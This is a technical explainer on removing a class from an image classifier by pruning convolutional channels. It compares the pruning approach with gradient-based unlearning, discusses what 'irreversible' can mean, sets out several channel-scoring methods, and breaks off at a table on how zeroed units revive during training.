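# Removing a class from a neural network by pruning its channels: whether it can be reversed, and what it costs compared with gradient-based unlearning

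## What it means to remove a class, and what it means for the removal to be irreversible

Class unlearning is the removal of one or more categories from a trained classifier. An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most modern ones are neural networks, which compute the label through many layers of simple arithmetic using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, runs labelled pictures through the network, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each such shift is called a gradient step. What the network learns about one class is spread over weights it also uses for other classes, so removing the class is harder than deleting its pictures.

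Most unlearning methods are gradient-based, meaning they train the network further with gradient steps that push it away from the unwanted class. They leave the network the same size. Pruning deletes the parts of the network that respond most to the class. *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of this kind for convolutional networks, the type that most work on pruning a class concerns. Researchers often call pruning irreversible because the deleted parts no longer exist in the model file. People also use the word to mean that the network cannot learn the class again, which may not be true of a pruned network, and they use it in a couple of other senses.

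### One class out of ten

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures, 6,000 for each of ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. If a classifier trained on it must be made to lose its ability to recognise trucks, truck is the forget class and the other nine are the retained classes. Forget accuracy is the share of truck test pictures that the network still labels correctly, and retained accuracy is the same figure for the other nine classes. It is useful to report the two separately because losing trucks completely lowers the average over ten equal classes by at most ten points, and a method that destroyed accuracy on another class instead could give the same average.

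Wang and colleagues tested this case with a 20-layer ResNet, a common network design. The original network scored 91.50% on trucks and 83.33% on the other nine classes. A new network trained only on those nine classes scored 0% on trucks and 86.33% on the rest. A network trained from scratch without the forget class is called the retrained reference, and most of the field measures unlearning against it. Nothing in this one can come from truck pictures, because it never saw any.

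A forget accuracy of 0% is a minimum requirement, and weak evidence of anything more. The fresh network never learned to answer "truck" because none of its training pictures had that label. An operator could get the same 0% from the original network in a second by cutting the truck output off the last layer and leaving everything else alone. *Machine Unlearning* (2020), an early paper on removing whole classes, describes a more careful correction that also changes only the last layer, and lists this shallowness among its limitations.

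Retraining takes as long as the first training did, which is why other methods exist. A survey by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), also titled *Machine Unlearning*, separates two targets. Exact unlearning produces networks that nobody could tell apart from retrained ones. Approximate unlearning only has to come close. Both definitions compare probability distributions, because training involves chance: the starting weights and the order of the pictures differ from run to run, and so does the resulting network. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual formal version. Let A be the training procedure, D the full data, S the truck pictures and U the unlearning procedure. Then for every set R of possible networks,

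Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε and δ both at zero, the unlearned and the retrained networks follow the same distribution, and the unlearning is exact. Larger values allow a larger difference.

Pruning fits this definition badly because a pruned network has fewer weights than a retrained network of the original shape, so their weights can never match, however similar their outputs. One can instead compare the pruned network with a retrained network of the same shape, or compare only the outputs. The survey calls a match in outputs "weak unlearning" and says that it gives no guarantee about the weights.

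Triantafillou and colleagues also distinguish between removing the influence of particular pictures and removing the concept they show. If a photographer withdraws 200 of the 5,000 truck pictures in the training set, a network retrained on the remaining 4,800 will still recognise trucks, including most of the withdrawn ones, as it should. If the request covers every truck picture in the training data, the two goals coincide. Removing a class normally means removing all of its pictures, so a network retrained without them is the right reference for either goal.

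People ask for classes to be removed for legal or editorial reasons. In face recognition, each class can be one person, and *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) includes an experiment in which a network trained to recognize ten people is made to forget one. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. The 2020 paper on last-layer correction expressly leaves it to legal scholars to decide whether unlearning satisfies that right. Other classes are removed for editorial reasons, because they should never have been included. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reports that annotators judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, to be unsafe, mostly because the labels themselves were offensive.

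### What a channel is, and what deleting one does

A convolutional layer slides filters, each a set of small grids of weights, across the picture and records how well the picture matches at each position. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse image that is bright where the picture matches the filter's pattern. A channel is a filter together with its feature map. Wang and colleagues show two examples from the thirteenth convolutional layer of VGG16, an older network design, trained on ImageNet. One channel responds to animal heads of any kind. Another responds to lettering, which helps the network recognize airliners and digital watches, and mostly does not respond to cats and dogs. Neither channel belongs to a single class, so any method that removes a class by removing channels has to deal with this overlap.

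*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) explains which weights are removed when a filter is deleted. If a layer receives 64 feature maps and each of its filters has a 3 × 3 grid of weights for every map, one filter has 64 × 9 = 576 weights. Deleting it removes those weights and the feature map they produced. It also removes the 3 × 3 grid that each filter in the next layer applied to that map. If the next layer has 128 filters, that is another 128 × 9 = 1,152 weights. The remaining network is smaller and faster, and an ordinary computer can run it without special software.

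Masking sets a filter's weights to zero but keeps them in the network, whereas deletion takes them out. The two can have the same effect on a given image, but a masked filter can be given nonzero weights again. *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020) describes a training method that relies on this by continuing to update the masked weights, some of which later return to use. Papers do not always distinguish masking from deletion. Wang and colleagues write that pruning sets values to zero, but a few lines later they describe a kernel with fewer channels than before. A removal can be judged by the shapes of the weight arrays in the model file, because deletion makes the arrays smaller and masking does not.

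Deleting single weights is less drastic than either, because it removes some of a channel's connections but usually leaves the channel in place. *Incremental Learning Using a Grow-and-Prune Paradigm with Efficient Neural Networks* (2019) defines pruning as "recoverable" if every neuron keeps at least one incoming and one outgoing connection and accuracy does not fall, so that later training can grow the missing connections back. Deleting a whole channel breaks the first condition because it removes all of that channel's connections.

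### Four claims behind one word

The narrowest claim of irreversibility is that nobody can compute the deleted weights from the released model. If the operator deletes twelve channels and publishes the smaller file, someone who downloads it will not find the 576 weights of any missing filter and cannot calculate them from the weights that remain. Deletion supports this claim well, but the claim has limited practical value because a network can recognise trucks with different weights.

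A stronger claim is that the class does not return after a small update. To test this, the stranger leaves the missing weights alone and trains the remaining ones for a few minutes on twenty truck pictures, or on none. If forget accuracy jumps from 0% to 70% while accuracy on the other nine classes holds steady, the removal was reversible in the sense that matters most to someone who fears misuse. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) counts a class as returned if forget accuracy rises by at least a set amount and retained accuracy falls by no more than another. The paper's update uses no real pictures and no earlier copy of the model. It substantially recovered the forgotten class after several recent unlearning methods, in some cases more than it did from a retrained reference.

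*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models, defines forgetting as reversible if a brief further round of training restores nearly all of the original performance, and irreversible if a significant gap persists. It allows as many relearning examples as there were examples to forget. For the trucks that would mean 5,000 pictures, which is generous. A removal could easily count as irreversible with twenty pictures and reversible with 5,000, so a claim of irreversibility means little without the number of pictures allowed for relearning.

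The strongest claim is that the class cannot be learned again even with plenty of data, so that someone with thousands of labelled truck photographs and a week of computing time would still fail to teach the pruned network what a truck is. There is good reason to doubt that ordinary unlearning could achieve this, because even the retrained reference, which has never seen the class, does not. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) took networks that had never trained on the forget classes and fitted a linear classifier to their internal features, using labelled pictures of all the classes. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, this classifier recognised 75.50% of the test pictures from the forget classes, compared with 4.61% when it was fitted to the features of a randomly initialised network. Features that separate cars from ships evidently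 also help a great deal in separating trucks from both.

Unlearning therefore does not guarantee that a class stays removed when plentiful data is available to relearn it. Model immunization, a separate line of research, pursues something closer to that permanence. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) aims for a network on which a harmful task is harder to learn than it would be from the raw input, while other tasks stay easy. Even there, the aim is only to make the harmful task harder to learn, and a sufficiently patient attacker can always start again with a different network.

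The last claim is that the operator cannot undo the removal without a saved copy of the old model. For example, an operator might delete the truck channels on Monday without keeping a copy of the original model, then learn on Tuesday that the request concerned a different model. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, calls this "structural irreversibility" and defines it as the lack of any general procedure for restoring the original behaviour without a saved checkpoint or retraining. Konduru argues that it holds for any method that overwrites shared weights, including ordinary gradient steps, so it is not specific to pruning.

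A careful operator can undo pruning by storing only the removed weights, which takes less space than a full copy of the model. *Towards Adaptive Deep Learning* (2025) and *Elastoformer* (2026) both describe networks that shrink and grow on demand. The pruning step stores the position and value of every weight it removes, and the growing step puts them back. For the truck classifier, a small file with the twelve missing channels would be enough, provided that nobody has retrained the rest of the network since. After such retraining, the old channels no longer match the rest of the network exactly, and only a full copy restores the old model.

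Because the claims are this independent, an experiment can support one without testing another. Counting the channels in the model file shows whether the weights are gone, but not whether the class will return. That requires a relearning test, which trains the network on a fixed budget and compares the result with the retrained reference. A class that comes back after 5,000 pictures refutes the claim about plentiful data, but doesn't show how the network would have done with twenty. No test on the released network can show whether the operator has kept a copy of the original.

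### When the operator may want the class back

A person who wants their face out of a recognition system has an obvious reason to want the removal to be permanent. The operator, however, may later want to restore a class, sometimes because removing it was a mistake. *Learning with Recoverable Forgetting* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2022) starts from another case, in which a rights dispute forces a class out of a model and is later settled. Its method moves the knowledge of the class into a separate module, about 20% of the size of the original network, and can reattach it without further training. Judgements about which categories are harmful can also change; *Towards Fairer Datasets* describes offensiveness as subjective and constantly evolving.

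Data protection practice also allows temporary measures. According to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the EDPB, the body that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation that is not yet sure whether it must grant an erasure request may restrict the use of the data while it decides. The report deals with personal data in general and does not discuss pruned networks, but masking a class during the assessment and deleting its channels afterwards would follow the same pattern.

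Keeping a copy of the original model so that the removal can be reversed carries risks. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) shows that an attacker with access to both the original and the unlearned model can infer features and labels of the removed data by comparing the two. Restoring a saved copy can also bring the class back by accident. The EDPB report advises organisations that cannot safely edit their back-ups to record erasure requests and reapply them whenever they restore a system. For example, an operator who restores last month's classifier after a disk failure would have to remove the truck class again.

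## Choosing the channels to remove

An operator who wants to delete the truck channels first has to find them, because the model file doesn't record which classes each channel helps recognize. A useful score has to compare a channel's response to the forget class, here trucks, with its response to everything else. Picking the channels that respond most strongly to truck pictures selects too many, because many of them also help recognize other classes.

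Wang and colleagues, who believed they were the first to use channel pruning for unlearning, chose channels with a score borrowed from document search. Other researchers have since used scores based on gradients or simple ratios. Different scores can lead to different channels being deleted. They all work best if some channels are used mostly by one class, but whether such channels exist is still disputed.

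### Treating channels as words

TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency) measures how well a word characterises a document. Term frequency is the word's share of all the words in the document. Inverse document frequency is high when few other documents contain the word. In a collection of manuals, "the" is common in every manual and scores close to zero, while "gearbox" scores highly in the few manuals that discuss gearboxes. Wang and colleagues treat each class as a document and each channel as a word.

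The calculation handles one layer at a time. The operator runs labelled pictures of every class through the network and records each channel's feature map. The ReLU function replaces negative values in the map with zero, and average pooling then reduces the map to its mean over all positions. Averaging these means over the pictures of each class produces a table with one row per class and one column per channel. The entry for class c and channel j is a(c, j).

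For the forget class f, the term frequency of channel j is its share of the row's total:

TF(f, j) = a(f, j) / Σₖ a(f, k), with the sum running over all channels in the layer.

A channel counts as active for a class if its entry is at least as large as the average entry in that class's row. With N classes, of which channel j is active for nⱼ,

IDF(j) = log[(1 + N) / (1 + nⱼ)].

The score is TF(f, j) × IDF(j). The operator deletes the highest-scoring fraction R of the channels in each layer, all at once. Wang and colleagues set R to 0.05 for ResNets on CIFAR-10, 0.10 for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNets on CIFAR-100, and 0.15 for VGG networks on CIFAR-100. In a layer of 64 channels, this means deleting about three to ten. To remove two classes, they ran the pruning step twice.

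Suppose a layer has four channels, which respond to cargo beds, outlines, grass and sky. There are ten classes, and the operator wants to remove the truck class. The scores below use natural logarithms. Another base would multiply them all by the same constant and leave their order unchanged.

| Channel | Mean activation on trucks | Term frequency | Classes it is active for | Inverse document frequency | Score |
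|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo beds | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.705 | 0.767 |
| Outlines | 0.6 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.606 | 0.091 |
| Sky | 0.2 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.788 | 0.079 |

The cargo-bed channel comes first by a wide margin, as it should. The outline channel supplies 30% of the layer's response to trucks but comes last because nearly every class shares it. Ranking it last protects the other classes, but it also leaves in place a channel the network may well use to recognise trucks.

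Oddly, the grass and sky channels rank above outlines. The average entry in the truck row is 0.5, so neither of those two channels is active for trucks by the method's own threshold. An operator who deleted two of the four channels would lose the grass channel, which would harm five other classes and remove almost nothing about trucks. A channel that is active for no class gets an even larger boost, because its inverse document frequency is ln 11, or about 2.40. With only 5% of the truck response, it would score 0.12 and rank second.

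This doesn't matter if a layer has enough truck-specific channels to fill the quota. But if R requires ten deletions and only four channels respond mainly to trucks, the method also removes six channels that respond to things like grass and sky. Because R is the same in every layer, the method can't skip a layer that has no truck-specific channels.

Average pooling also discards how a channel's response is distributed across the image. In an 8 × 8 feature map, a single value of 6.4 surrounded by zeros has the same mean as 0.1 at all 64 positions. A channel that responds strongly to a small part of a truck, such as a wing mirror, can therefore look weak in the table.

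### Scoring without collecting the pictures

Wang and colleagues designed the method for federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without sharing their data. For example, each phone could train the truck classifier on its owner's pictures and send only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. The server therefore has no truck pictures to run through the network when it receives a request to remove trucks.

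Each device therefore downloads a small program, computes the table of class averages from its own pictures and uploads the table. For ten classes and a layer of 64 channels, the table has 640 numbers, regardless of how many pictures the device holds. The server averages the tables, calculates the TF-IDF scores and deletes the channels. The devices then download the smaller model and fine-tune it on the retained classes. The tables reveal much less than the pictures would, though a server could still tell from an empty truck row that a device had no pictures of trucks.

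Scoring the channels involves no training, which matters on a phone. Earlier methods for finding class-specific channels relied on repeated optimisation or heavy matrix operations.

The experiments simulated 100 devices, 25 of which took part in each round, and varied how unevenly the classes were distributed among them. In the most uneven setting, each device held pictures of a single class, so only about ten devices had any pictures of trucks.

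The same score also works when one computer holds all the data. Wang and colleagues concede that it is less useful there, because an operator with full access to the pictures can use many more unlearning methods, some of which may be more accurate or require less computation.

### Scoring by ratio

A simpler way to compare a channel's responses is to divide one by the other. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, did this for neurons, the language-model counterpart of channels. Given one dataset to forget and another to retain, the score of neuron n is

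Score(n) = I(forget, n) / [I(retain, n) + ε],

where I is the neuron's importance to a dataset and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tried four measures of importance, including how often the neuron is active and how much its activation varies. The most reliable was the average size of the activation, ignoring its sign.

If the four channels' average responses to the nine retained classes are 0.1 for cargo beds, 0.6 for outlines, 0.5 for grass and 0.4 for sky, their ratios are 9, 1, 0.6 and 0.5. Cargo beds still come first, but outlines now come second. The ratio also has a natural stopping point, which TF-IDF lacks. A channel with a ratio below 1 responds less to trucks than to the other classes, so there is little reason to delete it. However, the ratio mostly ignores how strongly a channel responds. A channel that averages 0.009 on trucks and 0.001 elsewhere also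 has a ratio of about 9, though it probably contributes very little.

Pochinkov and Schoots used the score mainly to remove the ability to write computer code while keeping general text. They set the weights of 2% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers to zero, recalculated the scores, and repeated this up to 50 times. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, accuracy on general text fell by 5% when accuracy at predicting code fell by about 35%, and by 20% when code accuracy fell by 80%. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder, as one would expect, because the two skills have so much in common.

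The method did better on image classes when Pochinkov and Schoots applied it to vision transformers, which are image classifiers with neurons in place of convolutional channels. Removing "rocket" from a network trained on CIFAR-100 reduced its accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4%. For "mushroom", 3% of the accuracy on the removed class remained, and the damage to other classes was similar. They also found it easy to separate the bird classes of ImageNet from the rest. These results suggest that a visual class can be much easier to isolate than a broad skill like programming, at least in vision transformers.

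### Scoring by gradient

An activation measures how strongly a channel responds, and the rest of the network may ignore the response. Gradients come closer to measuring its effect, because they give the change in the network's error that would follow from a small change in each weight. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, base their score on them. For a group of weights g that a pruning step must delete together, such as a filter and the grids that read its feature map in the next layer, the score is

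S(g) = √( Σ ‖∇L_uni(U)‖² / [Σ ‖∇L(D∖U)‖² + ε] ).

U is the set of pictures to forget, and D∖U is the rest of the training data. L is the ordinary classification error. L_uni measures how far the network's predictions on U are from an even spread over all the classes, which is what a network with no information about the picture would give. The sums run over the weights in the group. S(g) is high when changing these weights would strongly affect how confidently the network classifies trucks but hardly affect how it classifies the other nine classes.

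Tai and colleagues divide each group's importance by its standardised value of S and delete the groups with the lowest results, rather than deleting those with the highest S. The importance measure, for example the sum of a group's squared weights, comes from ordinary pruning, which aims only to make a network smaller and deletes the least important groups. Under their method, a group with importance 4 and a standardised S of 8 gets 0.5, while a group with importance 1 and a standardised S of 1 gets 1, so the first group is deleted first despite its greater importance.

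The standardised values have to be positive, because dividing by a negative number would rank the groups least connected with trucks first for removal. The most common way to standardise subtracts the mean, which makes many of the values negative.

The method also removes far more channels than the TF-IDF method does. It removes half the channels in every layer of a ResNet-18, because Tai and colleagues want to shrink the network as well as make it forget a class. Many of these channels are removed only because the network barely uses them, so the number removed doesn't show how many were related to the forget class.

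Tai and colleagues compared several versions of the score by how closely the finished network matched a retrained and pruned reference. The average accuracy gap was 0.06 percentage points with the full ratio and 0.07 with only the numerator, which ignores the retained pictures. It was 0.71 with only the retained pictures, 0.73 when every group got the same score, and 1.09 with random scores. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the forget pictures. This may be because a fully trained network already fits the retained pictures so well that their gradients are close to zero everywhere and barely distinguish one channel from another. This comparison involved forgetting a random half of the training pictures, with all ten classes still present, so the ranking of scores could be different when a whole class is removed.

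These methods also differ in whether they score once or repeatedly. Pochinkov and Schoots found repeated scoring slightly better. One reason they give for repeating it is that deleting one part of a language model can cause another part to take over its function. Tai and colleagues got their best match from a single round, but they divided a fixed amount of training among the rounds, so using more rounds made each one shorter.

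### Whether a high score predicts the damage

Researchers were deleting single channels to see what they did well before anyone used this for unlearning. Much of that work concerns class selectivity, which *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) defines as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a channel's mean activation on the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its mean over all the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a channel that responds equally to everything, to 1, for a channel that responds to a single class. If one fixes the class to trucks and writes r for the ratio of the two means, the index equals (r − 1)/(r + 1). It therefore puts channels in the same order as the activation ratio of Pochinkov and Schoots, apart from the small constant, and evidence about one applies to the other.

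The 2018 paper found that deleting highly selective channels harmed overall accuracy no more than deleting others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but recorded the accuracy of each class separately. One channel in their network, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, responds to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points and on youth hostels by 23. Across the network, deleting a more selective channel tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class.

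Zhou and colleagues then deleted channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most harmed performance on a given class. Deleting five channels in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. Much of the network's ability to recognize a class thus depends on a small number of channels, which makes pruning a promising way to remove the class.

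Deleting the bed channel to remove bedrooms, for example, would harm the youth hostel class even more. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions earlier experiments in which deleting a channel did not always harm the class it responded to most.

The effect of deleting selective channels also depends on their depth. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that in a ResNet-50, deleting the most selective channels harmed overall accuracy less than deleting random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last layers. Because the measure was again overall accuracy, a severe loss in one class could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that selective channels in the earlier layers contribute little to the final decision, so an operator might do better to concentrate deletions in the last layers than to delete the same fraction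 from every layer.

The most direct method, used by Zhou and colleagues, is to switch off each channel in turn, run a set of held-out pictures through the network and record the accuracy for every class. This is slow. A standard 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 688 channels, so testing each of them on 10,000 pictures takes nearly seven million runs through the network, while calculating activation scores takes only one run per picture. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the scores first and test only the highest-ranking channels, leaving in place any whose removal lowers accuracy more for the retained classes than for trucks.

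### Whether classes have channels of their own

All of this would be of limited use if channels combined unrelated concepts. For several years, many interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network compute, thought that they did. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) describes networks that seem to pack many unrelated concepts into single neurons. The proposed explanation, superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several in the same neuron if they rarely interfere with each other. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most channels were like that, removing the car class would make the network worse at recognizing cats, and nobody could predict such side effects from what the classes look like.

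Late in 2026 several groups challenged this view, mostly with evidence from language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in a different Qwen model have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are mixed.

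*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) examines what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron can also serve unrelated topics at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both when the text concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it would affect both uses.

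Shone and Dunlap also found that many neurons usually have to be changed before the model gets a fact wrong. A neuron can have one clear meaning and still be only one of many that support a given piece of knowledge. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to process each piece of text, but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. The post does not test the 90% estimate. The number of neurons involved may be a bigger obstacle to removing knowledge from a language model than mixed meanings are.

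The 90% and 1% figures come only from language models, so it is less certain how much of this applies to image classifiers. Cammarata's essay covers the image classifier InceptionV1 and attributes its confusing neurons largely to flaws in the architecture. Hardly any neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Retraining the original design still produced messy late layers. The age and design of a classifier may therefore affect how cleanly an operator can remove a class from it.

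Even a perfectly clear channel can serve more than one class, as the bed channel does. Classes also seem to share channels in Wang and colleagues' experiments on the 20-layer ResNet, where deleting 5% of the channels to remove trucks cut accuracy on the retained classes from 83% to 21% before fine-tuning repaired it. Deleting channels in every layer may have caused some of that fall through general disruption, but accuracy should have fallen much less if the deleted channels had served only trucks.

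The size of the network probably matters as well. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories but did not mix unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. A large classifier is therefore more likely to have a channel for trucks alone. In a small one, trucks and cars may share a channel, and deleting it to remove trucks will also reduce accuracy on cars.

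## What deleting a channel destroys and what it leaves

Once the operator has chosen the channels, deleting them takes a few seconds and involves no training. Most of the network remains and can still be trained.

### What leaves the file

Suppose the cargo-bed channel is number 41 of 64 in a layer that receives 64 feature maps and feeds a layer of 128 filters. Deleting the channel removes its 576 filter weights and the 1,152 matching weights in the next layer. It also removes the channel's bias, a constant that shifts its output, if it has one.

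Most modern convolutional networks also normalise each channel. Batch normalisation takes a filter's output c and computes

y = γ · (c − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images; afterwards, the network uses stored averages of both. The model file therefore holds four numbers for each channel in addition to its filter (the two averages, γ and β), and all four must be deleted along with the filter.

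*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* describes deleting channels by creating a new, smaller network and copying the remaining weights into it. In the example, the layer's weight array shrinks from 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 to 63 × 64 × 3 × 3, and the next layer's array shrinks from 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 to 128 × 63 × 3 × 3. The old channel 42 becomes channel 41, leaving no gap in the new file where the cargo-bed channel was. If the operator forgets one of the arrays, such as the normalisation shifts, the mistake is easy to notice because the shapes no longer match and the network normally fails to run.

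The next layer adds up the contributions of all its input channels. Deleting a channel removes one term from that sum and leaves the others unchanged. If the cargo-bed channel outputs exactly zero on a picture of a frog, deleting it doesn't change the sum for that picture. If a picture activates the channel, the sum changes, but the next layer still normalises it with the mean and variance of the old sum. Those values stay in the file until someone updates them, usually by training the network again.

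### Shortcuts between layers

In a plain network such as VGG16, the operator can delete any convolutional channel this way. ResNets are harder because they contain shortcuts. A residual block computes F(x) from its input x using two or more convolutional layers, and the shortcut then adds x to the result, giving x + F(x). The addition works channel by channel, so x and F(x) need the same number of channels in the same order. If the operator deleted channel 41 from only the last layer of a 64-channel block, F(x) would have 63 channels while x still had 64.

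*DepGraph* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic way to find everything that must be deleted together. The program splits the network into basic operations and links them by two rules. If the output of one operation feeds another, both must lose the same channel. If an operation treats each channel separately, as batch normalisation and addition do, its input and output must also lose the same channel. A convolutional layer mixes its input channels, so its inputs and outputs can be pruned independently and no link connects them. Starting from the chosen channel, the program follows the links until it finds no new ones, then deletes the whole group.

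A 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 begins with one convolutional layer and three blocks that share 16 channels. Deleting one of these channels means deleting four filters, one from the first layer and one from the end of each block, along with all the weights that take the channel as input. Filters in the following blocks must also be deleted unless the shortcut to those blocks passes through a convolutional layer.

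Shortcuts make it harder to remove a class. The TF-IDF method scores each layer separately, so it may choose position 7 in one layer and position 12 in another, although the shortcut requires the same position in both. The easiest solution is to delete channels only inside the blocks, where the shortcut imposes no restriction. *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that earlier methods that skip the layers joined by shortcuts are limited in how far they can shrink the network. Skipping these layers also leaves any truck-specific channels on the shortcut path in place.

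The operator can instead delete the same position from every layer in the group. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* chooses the positions based on the filters on the shortcut and applies the same choice to the last layer of the block. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) applies one such choice to all the following blocks that share the channels. For unlearning, scoring the feature map after the addition would make more sense, because that map combines the contributions of all the filters in the group.

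Another approach deletes the filter from the block but leaves the shortcut unchanged. *OrthoReg* (2020) puts a feature map of zeros in the missing channel's place before the addition. *Asymptotic Soft Filter Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gets the same result by adding only the channels that remain. If R is the shortcut's output and C is the block's, channel j of the sum is Rⱼ + Cⱼ before the deletion and Rⱼ after it. The network runs normally, but channel j still carries whatever earlier blocks put there, such as a detection of cargo beds. An operator using this approach should run truck pictures through the network and check the feature maps after each addition, since the shapes of the filters won't show the problem.

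### Why nobody can calculate the missing weights

The original network's weights form a pair (k, d), where k is the weights the operator keeps and d is the weights the operator deletes. The released file contains only k. A different original network with the same k but different deleted weights d′ would have produced the same file. In the example, d includes 1,728 filter weights. If each is stored in 32 bits, they have 2^55,296 possible settings, all of which lead to the same file. No procedure that starts from the file alone can recover the right setting in every case.

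Some settings may still be more likely than others. Training produced k and d together, so k may contain information about d, such as the typical size of weights in that layer. The argument applies only to the released file. Training programs often save intermediate copies of the network, and some save a running average of the weights or the optimiser's record of past gradients. Any of these could contain the deleted filter or information about it.

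A second argument for irreversibility is that further training can't restore a deleted weight. A training program calculates a gradient for each weight on its list and uses it to update that weight. A deleted weight isn't on the list, so it gets no gradient.

That is true only if nobody changes the list. *GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) studies how to add new units to a network that has already learned something. The method appends rows to one layer's weights and matching columns to the next layer's. If either the new incoming weights or the new outgoing weights start at zero, the network's output stays the same, and the new units can then be trained. Someone could use this method to widen the truck classifier to its original size before retraining it. The new channels would not contain the old weights, but they could learn to do the same job.

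### When a zeroed unit starts learning again

Masking gives weaker protection. Some pruning tools keep the original weights in the file beside an array of zeros and ones, and multiply the two whenever the network runs. A file saved in that form still contains the complete cargo-bed filter. Masking removes the filter only if the operator overwrites its weights with zeros.

Even then, the zeroed channel may come back during ordinary training. To see when, consider a single unit

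h = ReLU(w·x + b),

where x is the input, w the incoming weights and b the bias. The unit feeds the next layer through a weight v, so it contributes v·h to a sum z. Let L be the network's error and g = ∂L/∂z, the rate at which the error changes with that sum. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂v = g · h

∂L/∂w = g · v · ReLU′(w·x + b) · x

∂L/∂b = g · v · ReLU′(w·x + b).

ReLU′ is the slope of the ReLU function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. At zero the function has a corner and no single slope, so the software has to pick a value. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the common libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and Jax all use 0.

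If w, b and v are all zero, then h is also zero, and so are all three gradients. Gradient steps therefore leave the unit unchanged, however many truck pictures the network is trained on.

If only v is zero, the unit still detects cargo beds, but its output has no effect on the next layer. Suppose a truck picture gives h = 0.9 and g = −0.5, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.1. The first step changes v from 0 to 0.045, and from then on w and b get gradients too. This is the worst way to mask a channel, because the unit starts affecting the next layer again with its old detector intact.

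If w and b are zero but v is not, the result depends on the ReLU's slope at zero. With the usual slope of 0, nothing gets a gradient, but with a slope of 1, w gets the gradient g·v·x and the unit starts to learn. Evci and colleagues changed their ReLU in this way so that units with zero incoming weights would start learning.

Many transformers, including image classifiers, use GELU instead of ReLU. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines it as x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. By the product rule, its slope is Φ(x) + x·φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density, so the slope at zero is 0.5. A GELU unit with zero incoming weights and a nonzero v therefore gets a gradient and revives without any change to the software.

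| What the operator sets to zero | With ReLU (slope 0 at zero) | With GELU |
|---|---|---|
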